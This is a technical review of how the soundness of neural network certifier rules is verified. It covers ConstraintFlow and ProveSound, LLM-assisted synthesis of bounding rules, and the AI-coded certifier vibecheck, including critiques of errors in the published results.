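Neither approach yet extends to tools like α,β-CROWN, which get much of their speed from GPUs. Verifying such a tool's code would require reasoning about PyTorch and the GPU kernels as well as the certifier. GPUs are also poorly suited to exact fractions because they are built to process large batches of fixed-size numbers. The Dafny program took 19 hours for a network with 1,536 hidden neurons, even though its method is among the least computationally demanding.

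Proof production looks more promising, because bound propagation already computes something close to Farkas weights. For example, α,β-CROWN attaches multipliers β to its sign assumptions. These are non-negative weights on inequalities, chosen so that the weighted sum gives a useful bound. Rounding errors in the weights would do little harm, because a checker could recompute the sum exactly and accept the proof if the sum still gave a contradiction.

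The difficulty is the amount of data. The straight lines that enclose a ReLU are valid only if the bounds on its input are correct, so a proof for one case would also have to justify the bounds on the hidden neurons. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of cases at once, and the Imandra checker took about 25 seconds to check proofs of less than 5 megabytes.

Each method of tightening bounds also needs its own kind of proof step. Elboher and colleagues note that when a certifier produces proofs, developers have to switch off any optimisation the proof format doesn't support, which slows the certifier down. α,β-CROWN relies on many such methods, including cutting planes and integer programming, and without them it would lose part of the speed that makes it useful.

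## Proving a certifier's rules sound for every network

Checking proofs takes extra work for every answer, and proving a certifier's whole code correct has so far been practical only for a very simple certifier. Singh and colleagues at the University of Illinois set out to prove only the transformer rules sound. A rule that is sound for every network needs only one proof, however often people use it. The group designed ConstraintFlow, a language for writing the rules, and ProveSound, a program that tries to prove them sound automatically.

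### Why rules are hard to check automatically

Proving a certifier sound for one fixed network would be fairly routine. A program could treat every neuron's value and bounds as unknowns, run the certifier on them, and use an SMT solver to check whether any value can fall outside its bounds. The result would hold only for that architecture, because the certifier may execute different code on a network with, for example, skip connections. There are infinitely many networks, so they cannot all be checked this way.

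One could try to cover all networks up to a certain size with a single large one, with every neuron connected to every other and a weight of zero representing a missing connection. With 10,000 neurons, a modest size, this network would have about 100 million connections. Singh and colleagues expect current SMT solvers to fail on a query about a network this large or take far too long.

Linear bounds add another difficulty because they can refer to other neurons. For example, a neuron's upper bound might be 3 - 2·n1, where n1 is a neuron several layers earlier. A checker can't tell from the architecture which neurons will appear in which bounds, because this isn't known until the certifier runs.

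Existing certifier code mixes the mathematics with memory management. Singh and colleagues describe libraries that store neurons as linked objects and linear expressions as large arrays, with pointers between them. A checker would have to separate the mathematics from the loops and pointers before it could prove anything, whereas in ConstraintFlow the designer writes only the mathematics.

### DeepPoly in 20 lines

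The ProveSound paper specifies DeepPoly, the linear-bound analysis in ERAN, in 20 lines. The specification begins with the shape, which lists what the certifier stores for each neuron. In slightly shortened notation:

```
shape (Real l, Real u, PolyExp L, PolyExp U)
  {l <= curr, curr <= u, L <= curr, curr <= U}
```

"curr" stands for whichever neuron the certifier is working on. The members l and u are numbers, and L and U are linear expressions in other neurons. The soundness condition, in braces, is that the neuron's value must lie between l and u and between L and U. ProveSound derives what it must prove from this line.

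Next come the rules, one for each type of layer. Each rule returns new values for l, u, L and U, in that order. The word "prev" stands for the neuron or neurons that feed into the current one, and "a ? b : c" means b if a is true and c otherwise. The ReLU rule is

```
Relu -> prev[l] >= 0 ? (prev[l], prev[u], prev, prev) :
        prev[u] <= 0 ? (0, 0, 0, 0) :
        (0, prev[u], 0, s*prev + t)
```

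where s is u/(u - l) and t is -ul/(u - l), computed from the input's bounds. These are the three cases of the pen-and-paper proof. The version in the paper's main text tests for l > 0 and u < 0 instead. With those tests, a neuron that is always zero would reach the last case, where the rule would divide zero by zero. The paper's appendix has the tests shown here.

For an affine layer, L and U are both the weighted sum itself, which the specification writes as "prev.dot(curr[w]) + curr[b]". The numeric bounds come from back-substitution. If e is the weighted sum, the upper bound is

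```
e.traverse(backward, priority, false, replace_upper){e >= curr}
 .map(concretize_upper)
```

The construct "map" applies a function once to every term of an expression and adds up the results. Here the function replaces each neuron by one of its numeric bounds, depending on the sign of its coefficient. The construct "traverse" applies "map" repeatedly on the way back through the network. The designer chooses:

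- the direction;
- a priority function, which determines the neurons to replace next (here, those in the latest layer);
- a stopping function ("false" means going all the way back to the inputs);
- a replacement function (here, one that inserts the neurons' linear bounds).

The part in braces is an invariant, a statement that must stay true throughout the loop. It does not affect the certifier's calculations, but ProveSound needs it for the proof.

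In the running example, "traverse" turns the sum of the two ReLUs into x1 + 2, and "map" then replaces x1 with 1 to give the bound of 3.

The last line of the specification, "Flow", makes the certifier apply the rules from the first layer to the last. Another certifier, Vegas, adds a second pass from the output back towards the inputs, which requires another "Flow" line and a set of backward rules. A designer can change the order without a new proof, because ProveSound checks each rule independently of when the certifier applies it.

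ConstraintFlow also has a type checker, which rejects, for example, a rule that returns a linear expression where the shape requires a number. Singh and colleagues proved that every program passing this check terminates on a finite network.

### A network made of unknowns

A ReLU rule involves one input neuron and one output neuron, whatever the rest of the network looks like. ProveSound therefore builds what Singh and colleagues call a symbolic network, which contains only the neurons that the rule uses. For ReLU, these are the input h and the output r, whose values and bounds are all unknowns. ProveSound assumes that h satisfies the soundness condition and that r = max(h, 0). It assumes nothing about where the two neurons are in the network.

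For an affine layer, the symbolic network has many inputs, up to a fixed maximum, and the weights are unknowns too. The inputs have no connections between them, because a rule that is sound for every network can't depend on such connections.

Some rules use the expressions within a neuron's bounds, and considering only two neurons isn't enough to prove these rules sound. Singh and colleagues give the example of a faster but slightly less precise ReLU rule for the case where the input neuron h is never negative. The rule takes h's linear upper bound, replaces each neuron in it with that neuron's bound, and uses the result as the output's upper bound instead of h itself.

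At first, the symbolic network treats h's upper bound as a single unknown, which has no terms to replace. ProveSound therefore expands it into

c0 + c1·n1 + c2·n2,

where the c's are unknown coefficients and n1 and n2 are new neurons. It gives each new neuron its own unknown bounds and assumes that they satisfy the soundness condition. The rule's result is then c0 plus two terms. The term for n1 is c1·U1 if c1 is positive or zero and c1·L1 if it is negative, where U1 and L1 are the linear bounds on n1. The term for n2 has the same form.

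The example uses two new neurons for brevity. In an actual check, the user sets the number. ProveSound analyzes the rule before running it to determine which bounds to expand, so the symbolic network stays much smaller than one that connects every neuron to every other.

### The query for the ReLU rule

ProveSound now turns the soundness condition into a question for the SMT solver Z3. For the ReLU case in which l is negative and u is positive, the essential part of the query looks like this in the notation of the earlier property files:

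```
(assert (< l 0))
(assert (> u 0))
(assert (<= l h))
(assert (<= h u))
(assert (= r (ite (>= h 0) h 0)))
(assert (or (< r 0) (> r u)
            (> r (/ (* u (- h l)) (- u l)))))
```

The first two lines select the case, and the next two state that the input's bounds are correct. The fifth line defines ReLU, where "ite" means "if, then, else". The last assertion negates the rule's guarantee, so it is true if r is below 0, above u, or above the line u(h - l)/(u - l).

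As with a property file, the query describes a counterexample. If Z3 returns "unsat", no choice of l, u and h breaks the rule. The correct result here is "unsat", for the reasons in the pen-and-paper proof. The query contains no weights, layers or input region, so the result doesn't depend on any of them. Each of the other two cases needs a similar query.

Now take the faulty rule that left out the constant. Its upper bound is uh/(u - l), so the last part of the query becomes

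```
(> r (/ (* u h) (- u l)))
```

This query is satisfiable, for example with l = -2, u = 2 and h = 2. ReLU then gives r = 2, but the rule allows at most 2·2/4 = 1. Z3 could return many other solutions, but this one occurs in the running example at the input (1, 1).

The query also exposes the halved constant, a subtler mistake that no output of the running example could reveal. The same values of l, u and h satisfy the query for this mistake too. The solver counts even a small error as a violation. With bounds of -0.01 and 0.01, for example, the faulty rule gives 0.0075 at h = 0.01, which is too low by 0.0025.

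### From the symbolic network to every concrete one

A proof about a handful of unknowns can apply to a network with a million neurons because the unknowns can take values that match any part of the network.

In an example from the ProveSound paper, a neuron in a concrete network has bounds of -1 and 3 and a linear upper bound of 3 - 2·n1. The symbolic network's upper bound, c0 + c1·n1 + c2·n2, matches it if c0 = 3, c1 = -2 and c2 = 0. c2 is zero because the concrete bound has fewer terms.

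The formal definition takes care over the order of the choices. A symbolic network covers a concrete one if

there are numbers such that, for all values of the neurons, there are expressions that make the two agree.

The numbers, which are the coefficients and numeric bounds, come first because a certifier computes them once, while the neurons' values vary with the input. If the numbers could depend on the neurons' values, the symbolic network might match each individual run of the concrete network without matching its bounds.

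Singh and colleagues then prove three statements:

1. The initial symbolic network covers every place in a concrete network where the rule could apply, as long as the sizes are within the chosen limits.
2. It still covers them after expansion.
3. If the rule runs on both networks, the symbolic result covers the concrete one. The proof follows the two runs side by side, one operation at a time.

If a rule failed on a concrete network within the limits, the numbers from that network would satisfy the query when copied into the symbolic one. So if Z3 has shown that the query has no solution, the rule holds for every network within the limits.

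The converse also holds for rules without "traverse" or calls to an outside solver. If such a rule is sound within the limits, the procedure can prove it, and if the proof fails, the procedure returns numbers that describe an actual network on which the rule fails. The proof can still be slow, because the queries involve products of unknowns and the worst-case solving time grows doubly exponentially.

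These proofs about ProveSound are on paper, in the appendices of a 111-page article. ProveSound is a Python program, and an error in it or in Z3 could lead it to accept an unsound rule, so both are part of the trusted code. The software package *ProveSound* (2025) is public, so others can examine its code and rerun the checks.

### Loops and outside solvers

ProveSound can't simply run "traverse" on a symbolic network, because the number of steps depends on the depth of the real one. Instead, it uses the designer's invariant and reasons by induction. For the upper bound in DeepPoly, the invariant is e ≥ curr: the expression is never below the neuron's true value. ProveSound checks two things:

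- The invariant holds at the start. It does, because e is then equal to the neuron.
- If the invariant holds before a step, it holds after it. It does, because replacing neurons by suitable bounds never lowers e.

ProveSound can then assume that the final expression satisfies the invariant, however many steps the loop took.

The designer has to find the invariant, so the process isn't fully automatic. A bad choice can prevent a proof but can't produce a false one. If a designer wrote e ≤ curr for the upper bound, the check of a single step would fail. With e ≥ curr - 1, both checks would succeed, but the invariant would be too weak to show that the final bound is sound, so ProveSound would reject a sound rule. In the ConstraintFlow paper, Singh and colleagues suggest that a program could find the invariants in future, since the soundness condition to be proved is known from the start.

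Some certifiers, such as Vegas and the zonotope-based RefineZono, also call an outside solver to find the smallest or largest value of an expression under certain constraints. ProveSound can't analyse the solver, so it relies on an assumption about what the solver returns, called a contract. For a minimum, the contract is that the returned value is no greater than the expression wherever the constraints hold.

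A correct solver meets this contract, but a solver that returns 0.001 when the true minimum is 0 breaks it. The certifier could then report a false proof even though ProveSound has accepted all its rules. Singh and colleagues say they use contracts because they have no access to the solver. That is a good reason to leave the solver out of the proof, but the solver is still part of the trusted code.

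### Rules that ProveSound verified

An early version of ConstraintFlow, which Singh and colleagues described in a short paper, could check three certifiers: interval bounds, DeepZ and DeepPoly. The ProveSound paper adds RefineZono, Vegas and Hybrid Zonotope, a variant of the zonotope domain. It treats CROWN and DeepPoly as one certifier because their rules are so similar.

The operations include ReLU, addition, multiplication, maximum, minimum, affine layers and three kinds of pooling. Not every certifier has a rule for every operation, and the results cover 50 combinations. The table gives the number of seconds that Z3 needed for some of the proofs, on a single Intel i9 processor:

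| Certifier | ReLU | Multiplication | Affine layer | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly / CROWN | 1.5 | 2.1 | 889.6 | 196.7 |
| DeepZ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 854.5 | 364.9 |
| RefineZono | 1.0 | 17.2 | 330.0 | 376.2 |
| Interval bounds | 0.5 | 1.2 | 540.9 | 4.1 |
| Vegas, backward pass | 0.6 | 0.5 | 25.4 | no rule |
| Hybrid Zonotope | 1.0 | 0.5 | not tested | 10.6 |

ProveSound takes fifteen minutes to prove DeepPoly's affine rule sound, which is short for a proof that covers every network. The earlier version in the ConstraintFlow paper took about half an hour. The affine rule is DeepPoly's slowest because ProveSound also has to check the invariant. Max pooling takes longer for DeepZ and RefineZono than for the other certifiers because a zonotope's soundness condition is harder to state. Some choice of values for the noise symbols must give the neuron's value, so the solver has to handle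 "for all" and "there exists" at once.

To test whether ProveSound also rejects unsound rules, Singh and colleagues introduced random errors into the specifications. As in their 2024 test of ConstraintFlow, a program swapped operations or bounds, replaced one function with another that takes the same kinds of inputs, or replaced the input neuron with the output neuron. ProveSound detected the unsound rules, taking less than half a second for ReLU with every certifier.

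ProveSound could take up to half an hour to find an error in a rule for pooling layers. It proved the correct version of DeepPoly's max-pooling rule in 197 seconds but needed 1,396 seconds to find the error in the faulty version. In the ConstraintFlow paper, finding errors in affine and pooling rules had always taken less time than proving the correct rules. The researchers explained that a single counterexample is enough to disprove a rule, but the ProveSound times show that finding one can take longer than a proof.

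The planted errors are fairly crude, and ordinary tests would probably also catch most of them. They are useful mainly for testing the Python program. The theorem behind ProveSound is the reason to trust it on subtler errors, such as the halved constant.

### New rules without new pen-and-paper proofs

The main benefit for designers is that they can try a new rule without first writing a proof. Singh and colleagues wrote 40 new rules, covering five activation functions for each of the six certifiers in the table and two modified ones. They describe these functions (ReLU6, absolute value, HardSigmoid, HardTanh and HardSwish) as unsupported by existing certifiers. Each proof took 0.2 to 5.3 seconds, and finding a planted error always took less than a second.

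One such rule is DeepPoly's for HardSwish, a function that is 0 for inputs h below -3, equals h above 3, and is h(h + 3)/6 in between. The function's lowest value is -3/8, at h = -1.5, so the rule uses -3/8 as the lower bound whenever the input's range [l, u] overlaps the middle part. If the whole range lies in the middle part, the upper bound is the straight line joining the curve's points at l and u, which is sound because the curve bends upwards. A pen-and-paper proof would have to cover every combination of where l and u lie. ProveSound did this in about three seconds.

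The two modified certifiers are variants of DeepPoly. BALANCE Cert stops back-substitution after two layers to save time, and it uses a different rule for max pooling. Suppose three neurons lie in [0, 1], [1, 2] and [2, 3]. The last one is always at least as large as the others, but DeepPoly's original rule doesn't select it because its lower bound must be strictly greater than the others' upper bounds, and here it only equals the second neuron's upper bound of 2. The new rule allows ties and sets the output equal to the last neuron.

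REUSE Cert models how an existing DeepPoly implementation reuses stored bounds as a shortcut. Its shape has two extra members for these bounds, and the soundness condition also applies to them. The printed times for the affine, max-pooling and ReLU rules of both modified certifiers are the same as those for ReLU6, absolute value and HardSigmoid. This is probably a copying error, so it is unclear how long these proofs took.

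ProveSound can also prove a whole family of rules at once. In a new certifier called SymPoly, the lower bound for ReLU is

((1 + ε)/2)·h, with ε anywhere from -1 to 1.

The slope can therefore be any number from 0 to 1, and a single proof covers them all, so a designer could search for the best slope without checking each one. Another new certifier, PolyZ, stores both DeepPoly's linear bounds and a zonotope for each neuron and uses whichever gives the tighter numeric bound. Singh and colleagues report that ProveSound also verified PolyZ's rules.

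Rules for sigmoid and tanh cannot yet be proven sound this way. ConstraintFlow can express them, along with rules for the exponential function in the attention layers of transformer models, but the resulting queries may be undecidable, meaning no solver is guaranteed to settle them all. ReLU and HardSwish avoid this problem because they consist of polynomial pieces. Singh and colleagues propose using solvers that tolerate a small, chosen error. In the ConstraintFlow paper, they also suggest enclosing the curves between straight lines, but someone would then have to prove those lines correct.

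### How large a network the proofs cover

The ProveSound proofs cover networks with any number of layers, but they limit the number of neurons in a layer and the number of terms in a linear expression. The ProveSound paper repeatedly claims soundness for "arbitrary" networks, while the project page more carefully says "arbitrary (but bounded)". Singh and colleagues set both limits to 2,048 for affine layers and 10 for pooling. They also measured how the proof time for affine layers grows as the limits rise from 32 to 8,192. With limits of 8,192, a single layer can have more than 64 million weights.

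The limit for pooling is easy to exceed. A 3-by-3 max-pooling window has 9 inputs, but a 4-by-4 window has 16, which is too many for the proof to cover. For affine layers, back-substitution can make the expressions long even if each neuron has few inputs. Suppose every convolution uses a 3-by-3 window across 64 channels. Going back one layer brings in 9·64 = 576 neurons, and going back three brings in 49·64 = 3,136, which is more than 2,048.

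Singh and colleagues reply that they chose the limits to match the layers that existing certifiers handle, and that readers can use the reported measurements to estimate the time for larger ones. The limits are probably not a serious weakness in practice, because the affine rule treats every term the same way, so a mistake should already show up with two or three terms. That argument is informal, however, and the theorem covers only sizes up to the limits. A user with a larger network could raise them and run the proof again.

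The rules for single activation functions are less affected. The ConstraintFlow paper by Singh and colleagues assumes no limits for operations such as ReLU, addition and maximum. The ReLU rule needs no limit because its query contains only four unknowns, whatever the size of the network.

### What a verified specification leaves open

The specifications in the paper's appendix call the numeric type "Float", but ProveSound's Z3 queries treat the values as exact real numbers. This matters for DeepPoly's ReLU rule because its upper line meets the ReLU function at both ends of the interval. At h = u the bound is exactly u, so if a program computes the line in floating point and rounds down, the bound is too low. A program that implements a verified rule therefore still has to round outwards.

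ProveSound also verifies the specification, not the code of auto_LiRPA or ERAN, so it can miss implementation errors. For example, auto_LiRPA applied a correct average-pooling formula to the wrong neurons. In ConstraintFlow, the average-pooling rule receives its inputs as a ready-made list, and other software decides which neurons belong in it. ProveSound would therefore have accepted the rule without detecting the error.

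Singh and colleagues address this gap by generating the running program from the verified specification, so nobody has to write it by hand.

ConstraintFlow and ProveSound also don't yet support some of the methods in today's fastest certifiers. A ConstraintFlow shape describes one neuron at a time, so it can't express ERAN's PRIMA method, which bounds groups of neurons together. ProveSound checks each operation separately, so it can't verify a rule that treats an affine layer and the following ReLU as one step. Singh and colleagues think support for both could be added.

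## Designing new certifiers by specification, synthesis and AI-written code

A sound rule isn't necessarily useful. A rule that allows any output value would pass ProveSound's check but certify nothing. A systematic way of designing certifiers would need a notation for rules, a proof that each rule is sound, a way to measure how tight its bounds are and how much computation they take, and code that runs fast on real networks. ConstraintFlow provides the notation, and ProveSound can prove many rules sound. Precision and speed are harder to judge from a specification because they depend on the networks, so a designer needs a program to run.

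Cordeiro and colleagues observe that the main priority in neural network certification so far has been efficient algorithms and tools. The field therefore has plenty of fast code, but little of it comes from a machine-checked specification.

### From one neuron to a whole layer

In 2025, Singh and colleagues added a compiler that turns ConstraintFlow's rules for single neurons into programs that process a whole layer at once as a tensor (an array of numbers).

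The translation is simple for an affine layer. The rule gives h1 the coefficients (1, 1) and h2 the coefficients (1, -1), and the program stacks them in a table with one row per neuron. Back-substitution then becomes a matrix multiplication. The upper bounds on the two ReLUs give y the coefficients (0.5, 0.5) on h1 and h2. Multiplying these by the table gives (1, 0), and adding the two constants gives the familiar bound y ≤ x1 + 2.

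ReLU is harder to handle because the neurons in a layer can fall into different cases. Suppose three neurons have input ranges [1, 3], [-3, -1] and [-2, 2]. Layer-wide code typically computes every case for every neuron, then selects the right result for each. Here the upper lines have slopes 1, 0 and 0.5 and constants 0, 0 and 1.

The compiler also infers each array's shape from the specification and repeats lists where necessary, so the designer can't make the mistake that would turn h1 into 2·x1.

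Memory is another difficulty. A convolutional layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 values has 65,536 neurons, so a full table of coefficients between two such layers has about 4.3 billion entries. But with 3-by-3 windows, each neuron depends on at most 576 neurons in the previous layer, so fewer than 1% of the entries can be nonzero. Singh and colleagues designed a storage format that keeps only the blocks with nonzero entries and can also compress each block.

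The generated programs reportedly run the bounding analysis about as fast as hand-optimised ones. The leading competition tools also get much of their performance from branch and bound, cutting planes and tuning, which a faster bounding program doesn't replace.

ProveSound's proofs cover only the specification, so users must trust the compiler and the underlying numerical libraries. This is still better than writing each certifier by hand, because developers can concentrate their testing on one compiler. But a bug in that compiler could make every certifier it produces unsound.

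### Synthesis before language models

A designer who uses a compiler still has to think of the rule. Researchers had been trying to automate this step for years, usually with a loop in which one program proposes a candidate, another looks for a counterexample, and the first uses the counterexample to propose a better one.

Gu and colleagues trace the idea through several earlier systems. LinSyn, which Brandon Paulsen and Chao Wang published in 2022, finds tight linear bounds for arbitrary activation functions by numerical optimisation, then checks them with the SMT solver dReal. In another paper that year, Paulsen and Wang trained a model to produce linear bounds, but each guarantee holds only for a particular region of inputs. Amurth, also from 2022, searches for the most precise sound rule that a given language can express, and a 2025 extension handles combinations of domains. Neither version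 is certain to finish. USTAD, from 2025, produces a family of linear rules with adjustable parameters, all of them sound, so a certifier can search the family for the tightest rule.

LinSyn searches for tight bounds, and Amurth searches for the most precise rule available. The later language-model approach is easier to apply to a new operation or domain, but its search does not optimize for precision.

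### A language model proposes the rule

In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu and colleagues ask a language model to write rules in ConstraintFlow. The user describes an operation and an abstract domain in text. The system then works as follows:

1. It gives the model the grammar of ConstraintFlow, a description of the domain and two worked examples, and asks for several candidate rules.
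2. It checks each candidate for errors such as unmatched brackets, undefined names and sums of incompatible types. A second model tries to repair faulty candidates, and the system discards those that remain faulty after a fixed number of attempts.
3. ProveSound tries to prove each remaining candidate sound. The first success ends the search.
4. If every candidate fails, the system scores how far each one is from being sound. It puts the best one into the next prompt, together with its score and counterexamples.

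One of the failed rules that Gu and colleagues print is for HardSigmoid, a function that is 0 for inputs h up to -3, 1 from 3 upwards, and h/6 + 0.5 in between. The rule's upper bound should have been a line through the point (l, 0), but the rule multiplied the line's slope by l. For l = -4, u = 2 and h = 1.5, the function's value is 0.75, but the rule gives an upper bound of about -0.28. Without the extra factor, it would give a correct bound of about 0.76.

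The prompt gives the model part of the design, including finished back-substitution functions with their invariants, which a ConstraintFlow designer would otherwise have to find. It also includes a function for the slope of a straight line between two points on the curve h(h + 3)/6, which is the middle piece of HardSwish. HardSwish is one of the test functions, so the model received part of the answer for it.

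### Scoring an unsound rule

The program scores how wrong an unsound rule is, because the verdict "unsound" alone doesn't show the model whether the rule is badly wrong or nearly right. For a given counterexample, the program samples inputs from the counterexample's range and measures how far the true output lies outside the candidate rule's bounds.

The faulty ReLU rules from the running example show how this works. For an input between -2 and 2, the correct upper bound is 0.5h + 1. The table gives the amount by which ReLU(h) exceeds each bound at five sample points:

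| Upper bound | h = -2 | h = -1 | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5h (constant missing) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5h + 0.5 (constant halved) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5h + 1 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program multiplies each violation by a weight, which is larger where the function is steep, and takes the largest result. On these five points, the scores are about 0.26, 0.13 and 0. A model that had left out the constant would therefore get feedback that including half of it is an improvement.

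Gu and colleagues demonstrate the score on a HardSigmoid candidate that uses one straight line, from (l, 0) to (u, 1), as both the lower and the upper bound. With l = -4 and u = 4, the line is wrong by 0.125 at h = -3 and h = 3, and the weighted score is 0.014. Two other counterexamples score 0.019 and 0.023, and the system keeps the largest score. Using two separate lines avoids the error, since (h + 3)/7 is a valid lower bound on this range and (h + 4)/7 is a valid upper bound.

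The score is only a rough guide. In the HardSigmoid example, the weights are 0.114 where the function slopes and about 0.101 where it is flat, so the emphasis on steep parts hardly matters. And because the weights add up to 1, sampling twice as many points roughly halves the score of an unchanged rule. Neither flaw threatens soundness, because the system accepts a rule only if ProveSound proves it, even when the score is 0.

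Gu and colleagues also prove that the search converges if every accepted step lowers the score by at least a fixed amount. They set this amount to 0.0001, so a search that starts at 0.023 can take at most 230 accepted steps. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the language model will find the next step. If the search finds no sound candidate within a set number of attempts, the program returns its best unsound one, labelled as a failure.

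### How often the search succeeds

Gu and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, Llama4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On HardSigmoid, GPT-5 found a sound rule without needing a counterexample, while GPT-4o needed several rounds of feedback and the other two models needed considerably more feedback and repair. But GPT-5 relied on feedback for harder functions, especially GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU.

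Gu and colleagues ran each task several times and reported the best run, so a designer can't tell from these results how often to expect a sound rule.

In tests that removed parts of the system, Llama4-Maverick without the score wrote rules that were valid code but mostly unsound. When the repair step was removed too, many candidates weren't valid code. The first test apparently also withheld the counterexamples. If so, it shows that feedback about soundness helps, but not that the numerical score adds anything to the counterexamples.

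Gu and colleagues chose HardSigmoid partly because, they say, no sound DeepPoly rule for it existed, so GPT-5 couldn't have memorised one. But Singh and colleagues had already written and verified a rule for HardSigmoid in the ProveSound paper, published seven months earlier. GPT-5 could have seen that rule in training, so the test is weaker evidence of invention than it appears.

### Sound rules that are too loose

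The search stops at the first sound rule, and the score measures only unsoundness. Precision enters afterwards, when Gu and colleagues run the finished rules on image classifiers and count how many correctly classified images they can certify. The table shows some of the results for DeepPoly rules written by GPT-5. "9 × 200" means nine layers of 200 neurons:

| Test set | Network | Activation | GPT-5's rule | Hand-made rule |
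|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9 × 200 | ReLU | 85.57% | 85.57% |
| MNIST | 3 × 100 | HardTanh | 23.23% | 23.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 × 1,024 | HardTanh | 84.62% | 84.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 × 100 | HardSwish | 11.54% | none |
| MNIST | 3 × 100 | HardSigmoid | 23.23% | none |
| MNIST | 9 × 100 | HardSigmoid | 100% | none |
| MNIST | 3 × 100 | ELU | 14% | none |
| MNIST | 3 × 100 | GELU | 94% | none |

Where a hand-made rule was available, its figures match those for GPT-5's rule exactly, because GPT-5 had written the same rule in a different form. That is a good result for the system as a way to save labour. Gu and colleagues call the precision for the other functions consistently high, but the table doesn't support this.

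The tests were also easy. Pixels in the MNIST images could change by only 0.005, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 common in earlier work, and only one pixel could change in the CIFAR-10 images. Some of the perfect scores also look odd, since HardSigmoid networks with nine layers reach 100% while those with three layers reach less than 25%. A network that had failed to train and gave every image the same class would also score 100%, because the percentage is calculated only over correctly classified images. The tables don't give the networks' accuracy, so this explanation can't be ruled out.

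GPT-5's rule for ELU is sound but can be very loose. ELU maps an input h to h when h is positive and to e^h - 1 when h is negative. When the whole input range is negative, the rule's lower bound is the constant -1. For inputs between -0.1 and -0.01, ELU never falls below -0.096, so even plain interval analysis would give a lower bound about ten times closer to zero.

The sigmoid rule is worse because, when the input can have either sign, its linear bounds are the constants 0 and 1, which hold for any sigmoid neuron. For inputs between -2 and 2, interval analysis gives tighter bounds of 0.12 and 0.88. DeepPoly's older, hand-derived method for S-shaped curves gives a lower line that rises from 0.12 to 0.54 and an upper line that rises from 0.46 to 0.88. Gu and colleagues list no certification results for sigmoid networks.

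One remedy would be to continue the search after the first success and score the sound candidates by the area between their bounds or by the number of images they certify. The compiler makes this test possible, and the system's design allows it.

### The GELU rule

Z3 can't handle the exponentials and similar functions in GELU, ELU and sigmoid, so Gu and colleagues checked these three by hand instead of with ProveSound. The rule they print for GELU contains an error.

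GELU(h) is h multiplied by the probability that a standard normal variable is below h. The linear bounds in the rule are sound, but the numeric bounds rely on the paper's incorrect claim that GELU is monotonic. They are GELU's values at the two ends of the input range. GELU falls from about -0.004 at h = -3 to about -0.17 near h = -0.75, and then rises.

For inputs between -3 and 1, the rule as described gives the interval from -0.004 to 0.84. A certifier that relied on this interval would report GELU(h) > -0.1 as proven, although h = -0.75 is a counterexample. For inputs between -3 and -0.75, the rule would give a lower bound of -0.004 and an upper bound of -0.17, so the interval would contain no numbers. If the tested program followed this description, some of the images it certified on GELU networks may not be robust.

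The mistake is easy to correct. The lower bound has to be -0.17 whenever the input range includes the low point near -0.75, and when the whole range is negative, the upper bound has to be the larger of the function's values at the two ends of the range. A few random runs would almost certainly have exposed the mistake, since about three quarters of the inputs between -3 and 1 give a value outside the stated interval. A solver like dReal, which LinSyn used for functions of this kind, might also have caught it.

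The language model produced a plausible rule, experts in abstract interpretation read it, and without an automatic proof to catch the error, the false claim went into the paper. The error doesn't count against the rules that ProveSound accepted.

### A certifier written with Claude Code

Gu and colleagues use a language model for one small part of a certifier and check its output with a solver, whereas Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University had an AI write an entire certifier, called vibecheck. The name comes from "vibe coding", which means describing a program to an AI in ordinary language and letting it write the code. According to Ladner and colleagues, Bak and Wehbe built vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, mostly using the model Opus 4.8.

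vibecheck combines linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, integer programming and optimised ReLU slopes with a branch-and-bound search on the GPU. Nearly all of these methods come from existing certifiers. Bak and Wehbe describe only the search as "maybe new".

It came second in both tracks of the 2026 competition:

| Regular track | α,β-CROWN | vibecheck | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2,344.0 | 2,278.6 | 1,813.6 | 489.3 |
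| Counterexamples found | 1,182 | 1,161 | 1,093 | 695 |
| Properties proven | 1,982 | 1,947 | 1,586 | 683 |
| Incorrect results | 1 | 0 | 0 | 58 |

The comparison with nnenum is the most striking because Bak also wrote that tool, by conventional means, and he and Wehbe were both on the team that entered it in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, has a much longer history. Its development began in 2020, according to the University of Illinois' *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*.

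Vibe coding produced fast code, and the competition measured the code's precision and speed. The method didn't produce a separate specification of the rules that someone could prove sound. The competition report lists vibecheck's methods but doesn't explain how Bak and Wehbe looked for errors or how much of the code they read. Bak published an account of the development, *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding*, in July 2026.

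### What a clean record leaves open

Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers generally don't know the right answers, so they can penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Even then, the 2026 rules leave the dispute unresolved if the counterexample breaks the property only within a numerical tolerance of 0.0001. The tool that found it receives full points, but the organisers don't use it to mark another tool's "unsat" as wrong. This is fair to tools that disagree only about rounding, but it makes the results weak evidence about properties that narrowly hold or fail.

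vibecheck's zero is still worth something. α,β-CROWN found 21 more counterexamples than vibecheck did, so on about that many problems, and possibly more, vibecheck could have claimed a false proof that the organisers would have noticed. It didn't. On the other 1,161 problems with counterexamples, it found one itself, which says little about the code that produces its proofs. Its 1,947 "unsat" answers had to survive only the efforts of twelve other tools to refute them.

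Agreement with those tools is also weaker evidence for vibecheck than it would be for an independently designed certifier. Like several of them, vibecheck uses Gurobi. Opus 4.8 may also have been trained on their public code and could then have reproduced a mistake such as auto_LiRPA's old average-pooling error, though nobody has shown that it did.

### Whether design still needs experts

Singh and colleagues argued that certifier design was limited to people who could both prove rules sound and write fast numerical code. vibecheck is good evidence that the programming is now much less of an obstacle. Two people built it in two months, and it outperformed eleven other tools, most of which research groups had developed for years.

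Bak's example is poor evidence that anyone could do the same. He has helped to organise the competition since at least 2021, wrote one of its established tools and co-wrote the 2026 report. He knew which methods to ask for, which benchmarks would expose a weakness and how to recognise a suspicious result. A newcomer with the same assistant might have obtained a program that looked just as convincing but failed on average-pooling layers.

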